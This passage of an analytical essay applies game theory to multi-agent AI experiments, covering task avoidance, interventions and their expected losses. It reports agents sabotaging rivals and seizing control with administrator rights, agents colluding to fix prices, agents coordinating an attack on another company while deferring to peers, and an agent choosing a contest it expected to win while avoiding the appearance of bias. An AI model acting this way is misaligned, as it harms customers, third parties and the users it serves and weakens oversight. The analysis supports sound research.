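The volunteer's dilemma has more trouble explaining why the avoidance lasted so long. If c is a quarter of b and twenty agents randomise as in the equilibrium described earlier, nobody takes a given task about 23% of the time. Five such rounds in a row would leave it undone less than 0.1% of the time. If c is 90% of b, the figure after five rounds is about 57%, so long avoidance requires hard tasks to be barely worth doing. (Agents that expect another chance to volunteer might wait longer than this.)

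Several observations favour habit:

- In one of Cursor's later designs, a single agent had sole responsibility for planning, so it had nobody to leave the planning to. It still refused to create more than a few narrow tasks. Lin thinks it had too many roles at once, which is also plausible.
- When instructions asked for "many tasks", agents created few. Asking for 20 to 100 tasks produced very different behaviour, although the payoffs presumably hadn't changed.
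- Lin, in *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, reports that agents avoid changing core code even when it needs changing, and attributes this to what they learned from working in codebases alongside people.

An experiment by Anthropic also suggests that the model matters. Groups of 10 to 80 agents spent 12 hours building a text-based game in a shared repository. In the 80-agent runs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed 876 and 980 sets of changes, but few became part of the game. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview got most of their changes accepted, but mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 did well while sharing files. All five models had the same task, so the payoffs the researchers set can't explain the differences, though each model's group might also have settled into a different equilibrium.

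In Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, by contrast, sixteen copies of Opus 4.6 worked without any hierarchy and locked individual tasks rather than a whole file. In about two weeks they wrote a 100,000-line compiler. They got stuck trying to compile the Linux kernel, because every agent hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' fixes. Carlini solved this by giving each agent a different random part of the kernel to test.

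So a lack of hierarchy doesn't always lead agents to avoid hard work. Cursor's agents also crowded onto one problem when Lin required every change to be free of errors. A single mistake held everyone up, and many agents abandoned their own tasks to fix it. This doesn't fit the volunteer's dilemma well, although an agent whose own work is blocked has more reason than usual to volunteer.

### What would decide between the readings

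All three readings predict that introducing planners and workers would help, so the improvement doesn't show which reading is correct. Planners can keep agents out of each other's code, assign each task to one agent, and replace a vague instruction with a specific one, and Lin's change did all three at once.

Cursor later ran a controlled comparison of an older and a newer version of the planner-and-worker system, but didn't include the original system without roles. Lin gave both versions the same models, time limit and task, which was to write a version of the database SQLite from its 835-page manual. With the model Grok 4.5, the older version made 68,000 commits (saved changes) in its first two hours, about 70 times the newer version's rate. It also had more than 70,000 merge conflicts (clashes between agents' changes to the same code) before Lin stopped it, while the newer version had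 fewer than 1,000 in four hours. The worst file had 7,771 conflicts in the older version and 47 in the newer one.

These figures show severe crowding, and Lin says workers facing a conflict tended to overwrite the other agent's change or abandon their own. However, most commits to the browser had no conflicts, according to Willison's interview *Wilson Lin on FastRender* (2026), so the amount of crowding seems to depend on the project or the model. The newer version also differed in many ways, including a neutral agent to resolve conflicts and a rule for splitting overgrown files, so the comparison can't show which change mattered.

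The comparison shows the danger of using commits as the payoff. The older version scored far higher on commits, but the newer one went on to pass 80% of a hidden test suite within four hours.

To identify the game in Cursor's second stage, an operator could use copies of one repository with a list of tasks already marked as hard or easy:

| Experiment | Congestion | Volunteer's dilemma | Habit |
|---|---|---|---|
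| One agent works alone | It takes hard tasks | It takes hard tasks | It avoids them |
| Twenty agents; nobody else edits the code for the hard task | Some agent takes it | Each agent often leaves it to others | Agents avoid it |
| Twenty agents; one learns that nobody else will do the hard task, but its code is crowded | That agent avoids it | That agent takes it | That agent avoids it |

The first experiment is the most valuable because it distinguishes habit from both games. Suppose agents choose a hard task first in 60% of runs when alone and 20% in a group. About 23 solo runs and 23 group runs, counting one randomly chosen agent from each group, would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

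Cursor could also start with its own logs. Lin says they record every message, action and command output with timestamps, but the posts don't include them. The logs could show whether agents took hard tasks more often when few others were editing the relevant code, or when the coordination file showed that nobody had claimed those tasks. Carlini's repository is public and its history includes the locks, so anyone could try a similar analysis.

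On the published evidence, a habit of caution is the likeliest explanation for the avoidance, but the record doesn't settle it.

### Three copies of one model and one backend

Anthropic's experiment with three rival copies has a much clearer design. The program to be rewritten was a backend (the part of an application that runs on a server), and the target languages were Rust, Go and TypeScript. Each copy had its own virtual machine, and the backend was on a fourth. Anthropic watched for four hours at a time and ran 120 episodes with each model.

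The researchers sorted the episodes into four groups by how they ended: one agent won by force (it shut the others out), all but one gave up, all agreed to a truce, or the agents never reached a settlement.

All the models soon assumed that the other agents were deliberately obstructing them, which led to the sabotage described earlier. The outcomes then differed widely by model. Most episodes with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or stayed unsettled. Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models mostly reached a settlement within two hours, and 98% of Mythos 5's episodes ended in a truce. In some Mythos episodes, one agent won by force, then reversed its actions and joined a truce. According to Anthropic, the older models failed because they did not consider the other agents' goals.

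Each model faced the same conflicting instructions, so the differences in their behavior must come from the models' own goals, beliefs or habits. We can't use one label for the experiment to predict what all of them will do.

### Chicken, battle of the sexes or pure conflict

We can compare the candidate games using just two of the agents, each of which can either press on with its own language or stand down. Standing down is the cooperative choice, so T, R, P and S keep their usual meanings. If both stand down, the backend stays in Python until a person decides.

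| Game | Payoffs it requires | Example: T, R, P, S | g | l |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicken | T > R > S > P | 4, 3, 0, 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Battle of the sexes | T > S, with S above both R and P | 4, 1, 0, 2 | 3 | −2 |
| Pure conflict | T > S, and the two agents' payoffs always have the same total | 4, 2, 2, 0 | 2 | 2 |

In battle of the sexes, each agent prefers its own language but would accept the other's rather than have no agreement. In chicken, each agent would rather leave the backend in Python than accept the other's language. In pure conflict, whatever one agent gains the other loses, so they have nothing to negotiate.

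The sign of l separates pure conflict from the other two games. Chicken and battle of the sexes have the same signs for g and l, so telling them apart requires comparing R with S. An observer can't make that comparison from the agents' choices to press on or stand down.

Some agents gave up, which is evidence against pure conflict, because an agent in that game always does better by pressing on. A Mythos Preview agent also worried about "an infinite deploy war that makes prod unusable" ("prod" is the live system), which suggests that it saw both agents pressing on as the worst outcome. The many forceful endings with older models fit pure conflict, but they also fit a game of chicken in which each agent expects the other to back down.

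The truces are harder to use because Anthropic's category combines two outcomes. In some truces, the agents explained their conflicting instructions and asked a person to intervene, which corresponds to R. In several Mythos 5 episodes, the agents tested the application's performance in each language and kept the fastest version. In the example Anthropic describes, the Rust agent got T and the other two got S. The first kind of truce suggests that the game is chicken and the second suggests battle of the sexes, but the post doesn't give the number of each.

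The Mythos agents that won by force and then gave up their victory fit none of the three games as they stand, because T is higher than R in all of them. Suppose, though, that an agent counts the other's payoff as worth a fraction w of its own. Switching from T to R then changes its total by

(R − T) + w × (R − S).

In battle of the sexes this value is always negative, because R is below both T and S. In pure conflict it equals (1 − w) × (R − T), which is also negative if w is below 1. In the chicken example it is positive when w is above 1/2. So the winners' reversals are evidence for chicken if the winners were considerate and their truces were joint stand-downs. But a winner may instead have reversed because it learned that its supposed saboteurs were colleagues with conflicting instructions.

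Until an agent knows it is dealing with a colleague, its choices don't reveal how it would treat one, so an analyst should code the early part of each episode separately.

Three additions to the experiment would help to identify the game:

1. Tell an agent about the others' instructions at the start, and replace the others with scripts that never stand down. An agent in pure conflict should press on anyway, whereas one in chicken or battle of the sexes should yield. If it never yielded in 60 episodes, its true rate of yielding would probably be below 5%.
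2. Offer an agent a choice between a joint stand-down and accepting another language. This compares R with S.
3. Give the reason for the rewrite in the prompt. "The company is leaving Python, and any of the three languages will do" should produce battle of the sexes, while "our team can maintain only Go" should make another language much less acceptable. If behaviour doesn't change, the agents aren't responding to their users' payoffs.

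### What the truces meant for users

A truce that benefits the agents can still be bad for the people they work for. In the performance contest, the Rust agent proposed the test partly because it expected to win, and reminded itself not to seem to be choosing a favourable measure. The Go and TypeScript agents then gave up their instructions. *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026) points out that two of the three users didn't get what they asked for. If those users cared only about their own language, they did no better than if the Rust agent had won by force. The commentary also warns against treating the 98% figure as an estimate for real deployments, since the researchers had assigned the conflicting tasks and given the agents administrator rights.

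The Cooperative AI Foundation's August 2026 review of safety incidents gives another reason not to treat more truces as unqualified progress. In the message-board incident mentioned earlier, OpenAI agents coordinated an attack on another company, Hugging Face, and some reasoned that they should continue because their peers were continuing. According to the review, OpenAI believes that training agents to work under an orchestrator (an agent that directs others) helped make them defer to one another. The review asks how readily agents will abandon their own task for one a group assigns, which is roughly what the losing agents did in the performance contest.

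Training that makes agents more agreeable could therefore reduce conflict while making collusion more likely. According to the review, competitive training would probably have the opposite problem. The review also argues that testing each agent alone isn't enough, because a group may lack the safety properties of its members. It acknowledges that the public evidence is incomplete. OpenAI had turned off some monitoring for the tests involved, and it is unclear how much alignment training the models had received.

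### Crowded queues and matching prices

Two other experiments in Anthropic's post are each missing one number needed to identify the game. In one run of the job-queue experiment, agents sent 2.4 million requests and had 117 jobs accepted, about one per 20,500 requests. This looks like a prisoner's dilemma, but it is one only if the system would have accepted more jobs had the agents sent fewer requests. If 117 was the most it could accept, the agents were dividing a fixed total, which is close to pure conflict. A run with a cap on requests would show which game they were playing.

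In the pricing experiment, three to eight agents bought the same product at a wholesale price of 10 and resold it, each trying to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round, which is clear collusion. When they couldn't communicate directly, they matched one another's prices to the penny through a public listings board. Anthropic calls this collusion too, but competing sellers with identical products and costs should also end up with matching prices, at about 10. To tell collusion from competition here, we need to know how far above 10 the prices were, and the post doesn't include that figure.

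### The facts nobody recorded

In both main cases, the label depended on a fact that nobody had recorded, although each team watched its agents closely. More hours of the same logs wouldn't have supplied the missing fact in either case. For Cursor, it was whether an agent would have taken the hard tasks if it had been working alone. For Anthropic's rival copies, it was how the three users would have ranked a rewrite in another language, no rewrite, and a long fight.

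Researchers can measure outcomes for users fairly easily if they plan for it. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues (2026) built four environments in which simulated users shared something, such as a computing budget or a group food order. In all four, the group did worse when each user had a separate agent than when one agent served everyone. A leader and clearly stated priorities helped agents that shared a budget, while agents placing group orders did better when they were stopped from ordering before they had read their messages.

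Even this comparison isn't enough to identify the game, because a single agent serving everyone has more information than separate agents do, as well as a different goal. A third arrangement, in which separate agents all pursue the group's total payoff, would show how much of the loss comes from conflicting incentives.

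## Choosing an intervention when the classification may be wrong

An operator often has to act before anyone has established which game the agents are playing. Political scientists met the same difficulty with treaties. In *Coordination versus Prisoners' Dilemma*, Snidal (1985) criticised treating the prisoner's dilemma as the only problem of cooperation between states. He argued that the two games lead to institutions that differ in how formal, stable and adaptable they are. An agreement to drive on the left, for example, needs little policing because nobody gains by breaking it alone, but for the same reason it is hard to change later. An agreement to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma needs monitoring and penalties from the start.

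Fearon (1998) replied in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* that choosing between the two labels is often a mistake. States usually have to agree on terms first, which is a bargaining problem, and then stop each other from breaking them, which resembles a prisoner's dilemma. Two agents sharing a test server may likewise have to agree on who gets the morning before they face the problem of keeping to the timetable. Conditions that help with one stage can also hinder the other. For example, a long relationship makes an agreement easier to enforce but gives each side more reason to hold out for better terms.

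Fearon's point is a good reason to consider combining measures. The operator still has to know what each one does.

### What each intervention does

The calculations below use four payoff tables from the first section and treat each hour as a separate game.

| | T | R | P | S | g | l |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Stag hunt | 3 | 4 | 3 | 0 | −1 | 3 |
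| Chicken | 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Deadlock | 5 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 4 | 3 |

Charging an agent c runs for grabbing lowers both g and l by c. If c is larger than both, each agent does best by holding back, whatever the other does. In the prisoner's dilemma, a charge of 2.5 is enough. It raises the two agents' total from 2 runs to 6, and no charge is collected because neither agent grabs. A charge of only 1.5 leaves g at 0.5 and l at −0.5, which turns the game into chicken. In the stag hunt, only a charge above 3 rules out mutual grabbing, but a charge of 1 lowers how confident an agent must be that the other will hold back, from 75% to 50%, for holding back to be its better choice. In deadlock, a charge above 4 also makes both agents hold back, but this cuts their total from 6 runs to 2.

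Non-binding messages do not change the payoffs, so they can work only by changing what the agents expect. In *Do Actions Speak Louder Than Words?*, Duffy and Feltovich (2000) use two conditions for a believable message from Joseph Farrell and Matthew Rabin. A message is self-committing if the sender would want to carry it out once the receiver believed it. It is self-signalling if the sender wants the receiver to believe it only when it is true. "I will hold back" meets both conditions in this stag hunt and neither in the prisoner's dilemma. In chicken, "I will grab" is self-committing but not self-signalling, because an agent would want the other to believe it even if it were false.

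Duffy and Feltovich had people play all three games for ten rounds each, with a new partner every round. In some sessions one partner sent a message about what they would do, and in others one partner saw the other's previous choice.

| | No information | Message | Previous choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma: cooperative choices | 22% | 40% | 40% |
| Stag hunt: pairs that reached an equilibrium | 51% | 84% | 67% |
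| Chicken: pairs that reached an equilibrium | 48% | 53% | 44% |

Messages helped most in the stag hunt, as the theory predicts. But they also nearly doubled cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, where it predicts no effect, so an operator who sees messages help can't conclude that the game was a stag hunt.

A promise to cooperate can be uninformative even in a stag hunt. Charness (1998), in *Pre-Play Communication and Credibility*, tested a conjecture by Robert Aumann about a version in which agreeing to cooperate "conveys no information about what the players will do". This can happen when T is larger than P. If T were 3.5 in the stag hunt above, an agent that planned to grab would still want the other to hold back, so it would promise to hold back too. Duffy and Feltovich, in *Words, Deeds and Lies*, found that several signals led to better outcomes when they pointed to the same action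 and worse ones when they conflicted.

A shared signal, such as a coin toss that both agents can see, can assign each hour to one of them. An agent will follow it if g is positive and l is negative, which is true only in chicken. If agents in chicken would otherwise each grab at random half the time, the signal raises their total from 4 runs to 5 and splits the runs equally over time. In the other three games, the agent not assigned the hour does better by grabbing.

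Binding commitments can be joint or one-sided. The joint limit described earlier takes effect only if both agents accept it. They should accept it in the prisoner's dilemma but not in deadlock. They should also accept it in a stag hunt where both are grabbing, because each then completes 4 runs instead of 3. In chicken, they accept if they would otherwise choose at random, but an agent that expects to be the only one grabbing will refuse. A one-sided commitment to hold back solves the stag hunt, because the other agent then does best by holding back too. It doesn't solve the prisoner's dilemma, because the other agent still does best by grabbing. In chicken, each agent would like to be the first to commit to grabbing, and if both commit, the server crashes.

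*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared several such mechanisms on six language models in four social dilemmas. On a scale where 0% means that everyone defects and 100% that everyone cooperates, the average payoff was 7% with no mechanism. It was 80% when agents could propose and vote on contracts with payments between players, 70% when they could delegate their choice to a mediator with a published plan, and 59% when they met the same partner repeatedly. Showing agents the records of changing partners raised it only to 23% or 32%, depending on how much history they saw. But contracts were the only mechanism that failed to solve a stag hunt for GPT-4o and a small Qwen model, perhaps because they are too complicated for less capable models to reason about.

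Disclosure here means that B sees A's choice before making its own. In the stag hunt A can then safely hold back, knowing that B will match it. In chicken A grabs and B yields, so they avoid the crash. B grabs regardless in the prisoner's dilemma and deadlock. (If the agents meet again, disclosure also lets them punish each other, which can help in the prisoner's dilemma.)

A lead agent that only gives advice is a source of messages or signals, but one that controls the server is in effect the only player. Given the payoffs and the goal of maximizing their total, it picks the best cell in any payoff table. The operator then doesn't need to classify the game, but someone still has to measure the payoffs, including R and P, for the lead agent to use.

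The next table gives the two agents' total runs per hour, assuming that both agents in the stag hunt start out grabbing, agents in chicken choose at random, and only one agent sends messages.

| Intervention | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt | Chicken | Deadlock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Charge that stops all grabbing | 6 | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Messages | 2 | 8 | 5 | 6 |
| Signal that assigns turns | 2 | 6 | 5 | 6 |
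| Joint limit that both must accept | 6 | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| B sees A's choice | 2 | 8 | 5 | 6 |
| Lead agent with control and full information | 6 | 8 | 6 | 6 |

### A charge that leaves the server idle

With these numbers, a charge also works in chicken, because two agents complete 6 runs in total when both hold back and only 5 when one grabs and the other holds back. Other games with the same signs of g and l behave very differently.

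Suppose the server can run only one large job at a time. Each hour, each agent goes ahead with a job or waits. An agent that goes alone gets 4, and the one that waits gets 1, because it can reuse the files the job leaves behind. If both go, the server crashes and each loses 5. If both wait, neither gets anything.

| | B waits | B goes |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | 0, 0 | 1, 4 |
| A goes | 4, 1 | −5, −5 |

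Here T = 4, S = 1, R = 0 and P = −5, so g = 4 and l = −6. Suppose a signal assigns turns. If the other agent follows the signal, the agent whose turn it is gets 4 by going and 0 by waiting, and the agent whose turn it isn't gets 1 by waiting and −5 by going. So both follow the signal, and their combined payoff is 5 every hour.

Suppose the operator sees the crashes, mistakes the game for a prisoner's dilemma and charges 5 for going. Going alone is now worth −1 and waiting is worth 0, so g is −1 and l is −11. Both agents wait every hour, so the total is 0. The crashes stop, so the operator may well think the charge worked.

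Doing nothing would have been better. In the equilibrium where both agents randomise, each waits 60% of the time and gets 0.4 on average, for a total of 0.8. A small charge of 1.5 would have been better still, because each agent would then wait 75% of the time and the total, counting the money collected, would be 1.25. The operator's worst mistake was to make the charge large enough to stop all use, which would be right in a prisoner's dilemma. The operator could have avoided this by comparing 2R with T + S, since 2R is 0 and T + S is 5.

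### When cooperation is the harm

These totals count only the two agents. In the market from the section on prices, each seller earns 22.3 per period at the competitive price and 33.7 at the monopoly price, so a joint limit on price cuts or a lead agent in charge of both sellers would add 22.8 to their total. With the same demand formula, the customers' benefit (what the products are worth to them minus what they pay) falls from about 72 to about 32, so customers lose nearly twice what the sellers gain. Since some models already fix prices when they can, an operator who gives them contracts or a private channel to "help them cooperate" may be giving them what they still need to form a cartel.

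Disclosure can do the same without any agreement. In 1993 the Danish competition authority decided to publish the prices individual firms actually charged for ready-mixed concrete, expecting buyers to shop around and push prices down. Albaek, Møllgaard and Overgaard (1997), in *Government-Assisted Oligopoly Coordination?*, report that average prices rose by 15–20% within a year, while inflation was 1–2%. Firms had competed through secret discounts, and publication let each firm see when a rival undercut it.

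The evidence that publication itself raised prices is fairly strong, though it comes from a single industry with no control group. The main alternative explanation is rising demand, because construction was recovering from a recession. But wages and energy prices barely moved, the price of cement fell, and concrete production in 1994 was still below its 1991 level. Prices also rose most steeply around Aarhus, where the firms whose prices were published made up nearly the whole local market.

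### What has worked for groups of agents

Disclosure can also hurt agents that aren't colluding. In *Who Should Know What?*, Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) ran auctions in which three buyers and three sellers each named one price at the same time. The auction matched the highest bid with the lowest asking price, then the next pair, and so on, as long as the bid was at least as high as the asking price. Each agent knew its own valuation. Some groups also saw how the other agents' valuations ranked, and others saw the exact figures.

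With rankings, groups of Claude Opus 5.5 achieved 94.6% of the possible gains from trade, compared with 64.1% with exact figures. Groups of Grok 4.7 dropped from 97.4% to 62.1%. The auction still matched the right buyers with the right sellers, but sellers asked for more and buyers offered less, so many of these pairs didn't trade.

A small example suggests why. A buyer values the item at 80, a seller's cost is 20, and any trade happens halfway between their prices. The buyer can bid 70 (soft) or 40 (hard), and the seller can ask 30 (soft) or 60 (hard).

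| Gains (seller, buyer) | Buyer soft | Buyer hard |
|---|---|---|
| Seller soft | 30, 30 | 15, 45 |
| Seller hard | 45, 15 | 0, 0 |

This is chicken, with g = 15 and l = −15. An agent that knows the other's exact valuation knows how hard it can push, but when both push hard, they fail to trade.

More information sometimes helped. When two agents traded two kinds of resource, exact figures lowered the gains of GPT-6 Sol from 97.7% to 90.8% but raised those of GPT-6 Luna from 68.9% to 79.0%. With ten kinds of resource, where good trades are harder to find, exact figures helped nine of the ten models. A mediator that had the exact figures and aimed for the highest total came close to the best possible result in markets where agents negotiating directly did better with rankings than with exact figures. It makes sense to give the exact figures to a mediator and only rankings to the agents, at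 least where agents bargain over a price. The confidence intervals in these experiments don't cover variation between repeated runs of the same prompt, so the smaller differences between models may not be reliable.

Paliskara and colleagues have the most useful evidence on agents that share resources rather than trade, because they tried to repair each of their four environments. They are releasing 74 scenarios from three of these environments as a benchmark, MAMUBench. The scores below are for Claude Opus 5. They show the percentage of the best possible result in the first two environments and the percentage of bookings that succeeded in the third.

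| Environment | Separate agents that can message each other | One agent for everyone | Fix that worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared computing budget | 30% | 64% | A lead agent |
| Queue to merge code before a deadline | 81% | 92% | Telling every agent the release manager's order of priority (97% with a lead that also named the change to drop) |
| Urgent clinic appointments | 70.5% | 84.3% | Instructions to book a same-day visit and act on second-hand information (95.3%) |
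| Group orders and bookings | About half the success of one agent | – | Blocking checkout until the agent has read its messages |

No single fix works across the table. Adding a lead raised scores at every group size in the computing environment, by 13 to 57 percentage points. In the environment with group orders, letting only a lead check out did no better than rerunning the failed cases (47.4% against 45.5%). The problem seems to be timing, because other agents had nearly always sent the relevant request to the agent that placed the order, but that agent had it in view only about half to two thirds of the time. A lead can't act on a request it hasn't read either. Messaging didn't always help. In the clinic, where agents also shared patient notes, Opus 5's agents did better when they couldn't message each other (81.0% against 69.5% on the cases that both groups ran).

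Most of the fixes changed several things at once, so the success of a fix doesn't reliably show which game the agents were playing. For example, adding an advisory lead with no power over the jobs also improved the use of the computing budget. Advice alone should achieve nothing in a prisoner's dilemma. But the other agents were also prompted to go along with the lead's decisions, which changed their goals, so the improvement doesn't rule out a prisoner's dilemma.

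The clinic's fix was a clearer instruction, which suggests that conflicting incentives weren't the main problem. Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) point out in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* that many coordination problems aren't social dilemmas, since an agent gives up almost nothing by helping. A charge would make little sense for those problems, and rewriting the instructions is easy enough to try first.

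### From estimates to probabilities

Suppose the analyst has estimated g and l from the agents' choices, in units of the noise, and the errors are independent:

- g = 0.4, with a standard error of 0.3
- l = 0.5, with a standard error of 0.2

If nothing else favours one value over another, the probability that g is positive is the share of a bell curve lying above a point 0.4/0.3 = 1.33 standard errors below its centre, which is about 91%. For l the distance is 2.5 standard errors and the probability is 99.4%. Multiplying gives the probability of each combination of signs:

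| g | l | Calculation | Probability | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| + | + | 0.909 × 0.994 | 90% | Prisoner's dilemma or deadlock |
| − | + | 0.091 × 0.994 | 9% | Stag hunt |
| + | − | 0.909 × 0.006 | 1% | Chicken |
| − | − | 0.091 × 0.006 | Under 0.1% | Harmony |

Correlated errors would make little difference here, because the chance that both numbers are positive is between 90% and 91% whatever the correlation. A wrong model of how the agents choose is a much bigger threat, because standard errors don't allow for it. An analyst who isn't sure of the model should repeat the calculation with another one and widen the probabilities to cover both results.

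We can't tell from the agents' choices how to divide the 90% between the prisoner's dilemma and deadlock. Suppose we rerun the server and estimate R − P at 1 run, with a standard error of 1. The probability that R exceeds P is then 84%, so the probability of the prisoner's dilemma is 76% and that of deadlock is 14%.

### Choosing by expected loss

Manski (2019) argues in *Econometrics for Decision Making* that a decision rule should be judged across every state of the world that the decision-maker considers possible. The usual shortcut, which he calls "as-if optimization", is to pick the likeliest label and act as if it were true. Significance tests are no better as a guide. In this example g is only 1.33 standard errors from zero, so a conventional test would not reject g = 0, and a cautious operator might do nothing. Such tests ignore how much harm each kind of mistake does, and *Statistical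 inference for statistical decisions* (2019), an earlier version of Manski's paper, notes that they generally don't provide a satisfactory criterion for choosing a treatment.

To account for those losses, the operator can calculate how many fewer runs per hour each intervention yields than the best intervention for that game. The table below represents each game with the payoffs given earlier. The chicken column assumes the worst case, in which waiting wastes the server. The joint-limit row assumes that agents achieve 80% of the possible improvement, as they did with contracts in the experiments by Tewolde and colleagues.

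| Loss in runs per hour | Prisoner's dilemma (76%) | Deadlock (14%) | Stag hunt (9%) | Chicken (1%) | Expected loss | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 4 | 0 | 2 | 4.2 | 3.26 | 4.2 |
| Messages | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.04 | 4 |
| Signal that assigns turns | 4 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 3.22 | 4 |
| Charge that stops all grabbing | 0 | 4 | 0 | 5 | 0.61 | 5 |
| Joint limit | 0.8 | 0 | 0.4 | 4.2 | 0.69 | 4.2 |

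An intervention's expected loss is the sum of its possible losses, each multiplied by its probability. The charge has the lowest expected loss in the table, 0.14 × 4 + 0.01 × 5 = 0.61, and the joint limit's is slightly higher. If the probability of deadlock were 20% and that of the prisoner's dilemma 70%, the joint limit would have the lowest expected loss, at 0.64 compared with 0.85 for the charge.

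Manski also describes the minimax-regret rule, which ignores the probabilities and picks the option whose largest possible loss is smallest. Because of the 1% column, that option here would be messages or the turn signal, which are almost useless in the game that is probably being played. If the operator can rule out that column, the joint limit is the clear choice, since it never loses more than 0.8 runs and every other option can lose 4. Manski says no criterion is clearly best, but expected loss seems the better guide for a decision like this one, unless one of the columns contains a disaster that the operator can't reverse.

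The labels only summarize the payoffs, and if a game is barely deadlock, the wrong remedy does little harm. A charge that moves both agents from grabbing to holding back changes their total by 2 × (R − P). If R − P is estimated at 1 run per hour, the expected gain is 2 runs per hour, and the operator can calculate this without classifying the game.

### When more data are worth their cost

Knowing the true game for certain would reduce the operator's expected loss from 0.61 runs per hour to zero, so no study can be worth more than 0.61 runs per hour. A study is worth nothing if its result couldn't change the decision.

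A longer log of choices would not be worth collecting here, because the charge is the right remedy for both the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt. The extra data would help to tell those two games apart by showing more clearly whether g is positive, but that would not change the choice of remedy.

Measuring R and P again could change the decision. If each is measured for 16 hours on copies of the server, and outcomes have a standard deviation of 2 runs, the standard error of R − P is about 0.7. If the true difference is 2 runs in either direction, the estimate will have the wrong sign less than 1% of the time. The operator would then drop the charge in the case of deadlock, and the expected loss would fall by 0.55 runs per hour, to about 0.06.

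If we count each of the 32 hours as 3 test runs, the study takes the equivalent of 96 runs, and its benefits make up for that after about 175 hours, or a week. It isn't worth doing for agents that the operator will replace tomorrow. With 100 similar servers, the benefits make up for the study in under two hours.

### Can robust measures replace the label?

An operator might object that all this is unnecessary. Rate limits cap the damage any agent can do, logs show which agent caused it, and reversible actions let the operator undo it. These measures don't depend on g and l. That is a serious advantage, because even Cursor and Anthropic, which watched their agents closely, did not publish enough to identify the games.

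The objection is partly right. Such measures are a sensible first step, and they matter more than any classification where a mistake could be catastrophic, but they also change the game. Suppose a rate limit prevents the crash in the chicken game from the first table, so that each agent completes 1.5 runs when both grab. Then l = 1.5 − 1 = 0.5 while g is still 1, and the game has become a prisoner's dilemma. Agents that used to take turns for a total of 5 runs will now both grab, for a total of 3. The limit may still be worth having if crashes hurt other people, but the operator should expect to need another intervention as well.

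The computing environment built by Paliskara and colleagues already had a cap on tokens per minute and a public record of who cancelled each job, but neither measure determined whose jobs should give way. The separate agents still reached only 30% of the best possible result with Opus 5, and 12% with Claude Sonnet 5. The cap also added to the waste, because the system interrupted jobs when demand exceeded the cap and billed for redoing the lost work.

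A log that only the operator can read is harmless in any of these games, but one that competing sellers can read helps them coordinate prices, as the Danish price list did. Making a remedy reversible has no such drawback, and it reduces every entry in the loss table because the operator can withdraw a mistaken remedy after a few hours.

### A pilot that also tests the label

An operator who can reverse an intervention can use it as an experiment. The trick is to choose one that should produce different results in the games that are still possible. A temporary charge of 5 runs on grabbing does this well, provided the operator measures completed runs and keeps watching after the charge ends:

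| Game | While the charge is on | After it ends |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Runs per agent rise from 1 to 3 | Both grab again |
| Stag hunt | Runs per agent rise from 3 to 4 | Both may keep holding back |
| Deadlock | Runs per agent fall from 3 to 1 | Both grab again |
| Chicken where waiting wastes the server | The server sits idle | The crashes return |

The rate of grabbing during the pilot is the least informative result, because a charge this large should stop grabbing in all four games. In a stag hunt, restraint should continue after the pilot only if the agents remember it, since agents that forget it have no new reason to trust each other. Continued restraint also fits a prisoner's dilemma between agents that expect to meet again, because their choice of long-term plan can itself be a stag hunt.

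The operator should apply the charge to whole servers chosen at random, for the reasons given in the section on reruns. A third group of servers should get the same notice with a charge of zero. If agents in that group also stop grabbing, they are responding to the notice's wording rather than the charge.

About 16 servers in each group are enough to detect a difference of 2 runs when outcomes have a standard deviation of 2, but a smaller pilot can still shift the probabilities. Suppose that with four servers in each group, runs fall by 0.5 under the charge, with a standard error of 1.4. That result is about 2.7 times as likely if the charge truly lowers runs by 2 (deadlock) as if it raises them by 2 (the prisoner's dilemma). The odds of deadlock against the prisoner's dilemma rise from about 1:5 to about 1:2. The charge now has a higher expected loss than a joint limit, so the operator should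 switch to the limit or extend the pilot.

A control group matters even when the pilot covers only failed cases. When Paliskara and colleagues reran failed group orders with no change, 45.5% succeeded with Opus 5 and 30.3% with Sonnet 5. Without that comparison, the 47.4% success rate of the lead-only checkout would have looked like a large improvement.

The last thing to decide in advance is what result would end the pilot, such as a fall in completed runs on most of the charged servers. The Danish authority seems to have had no such rule. Concrete prices had risen by 19% by October 1994, but the authority did not formally end publication until December 1996.
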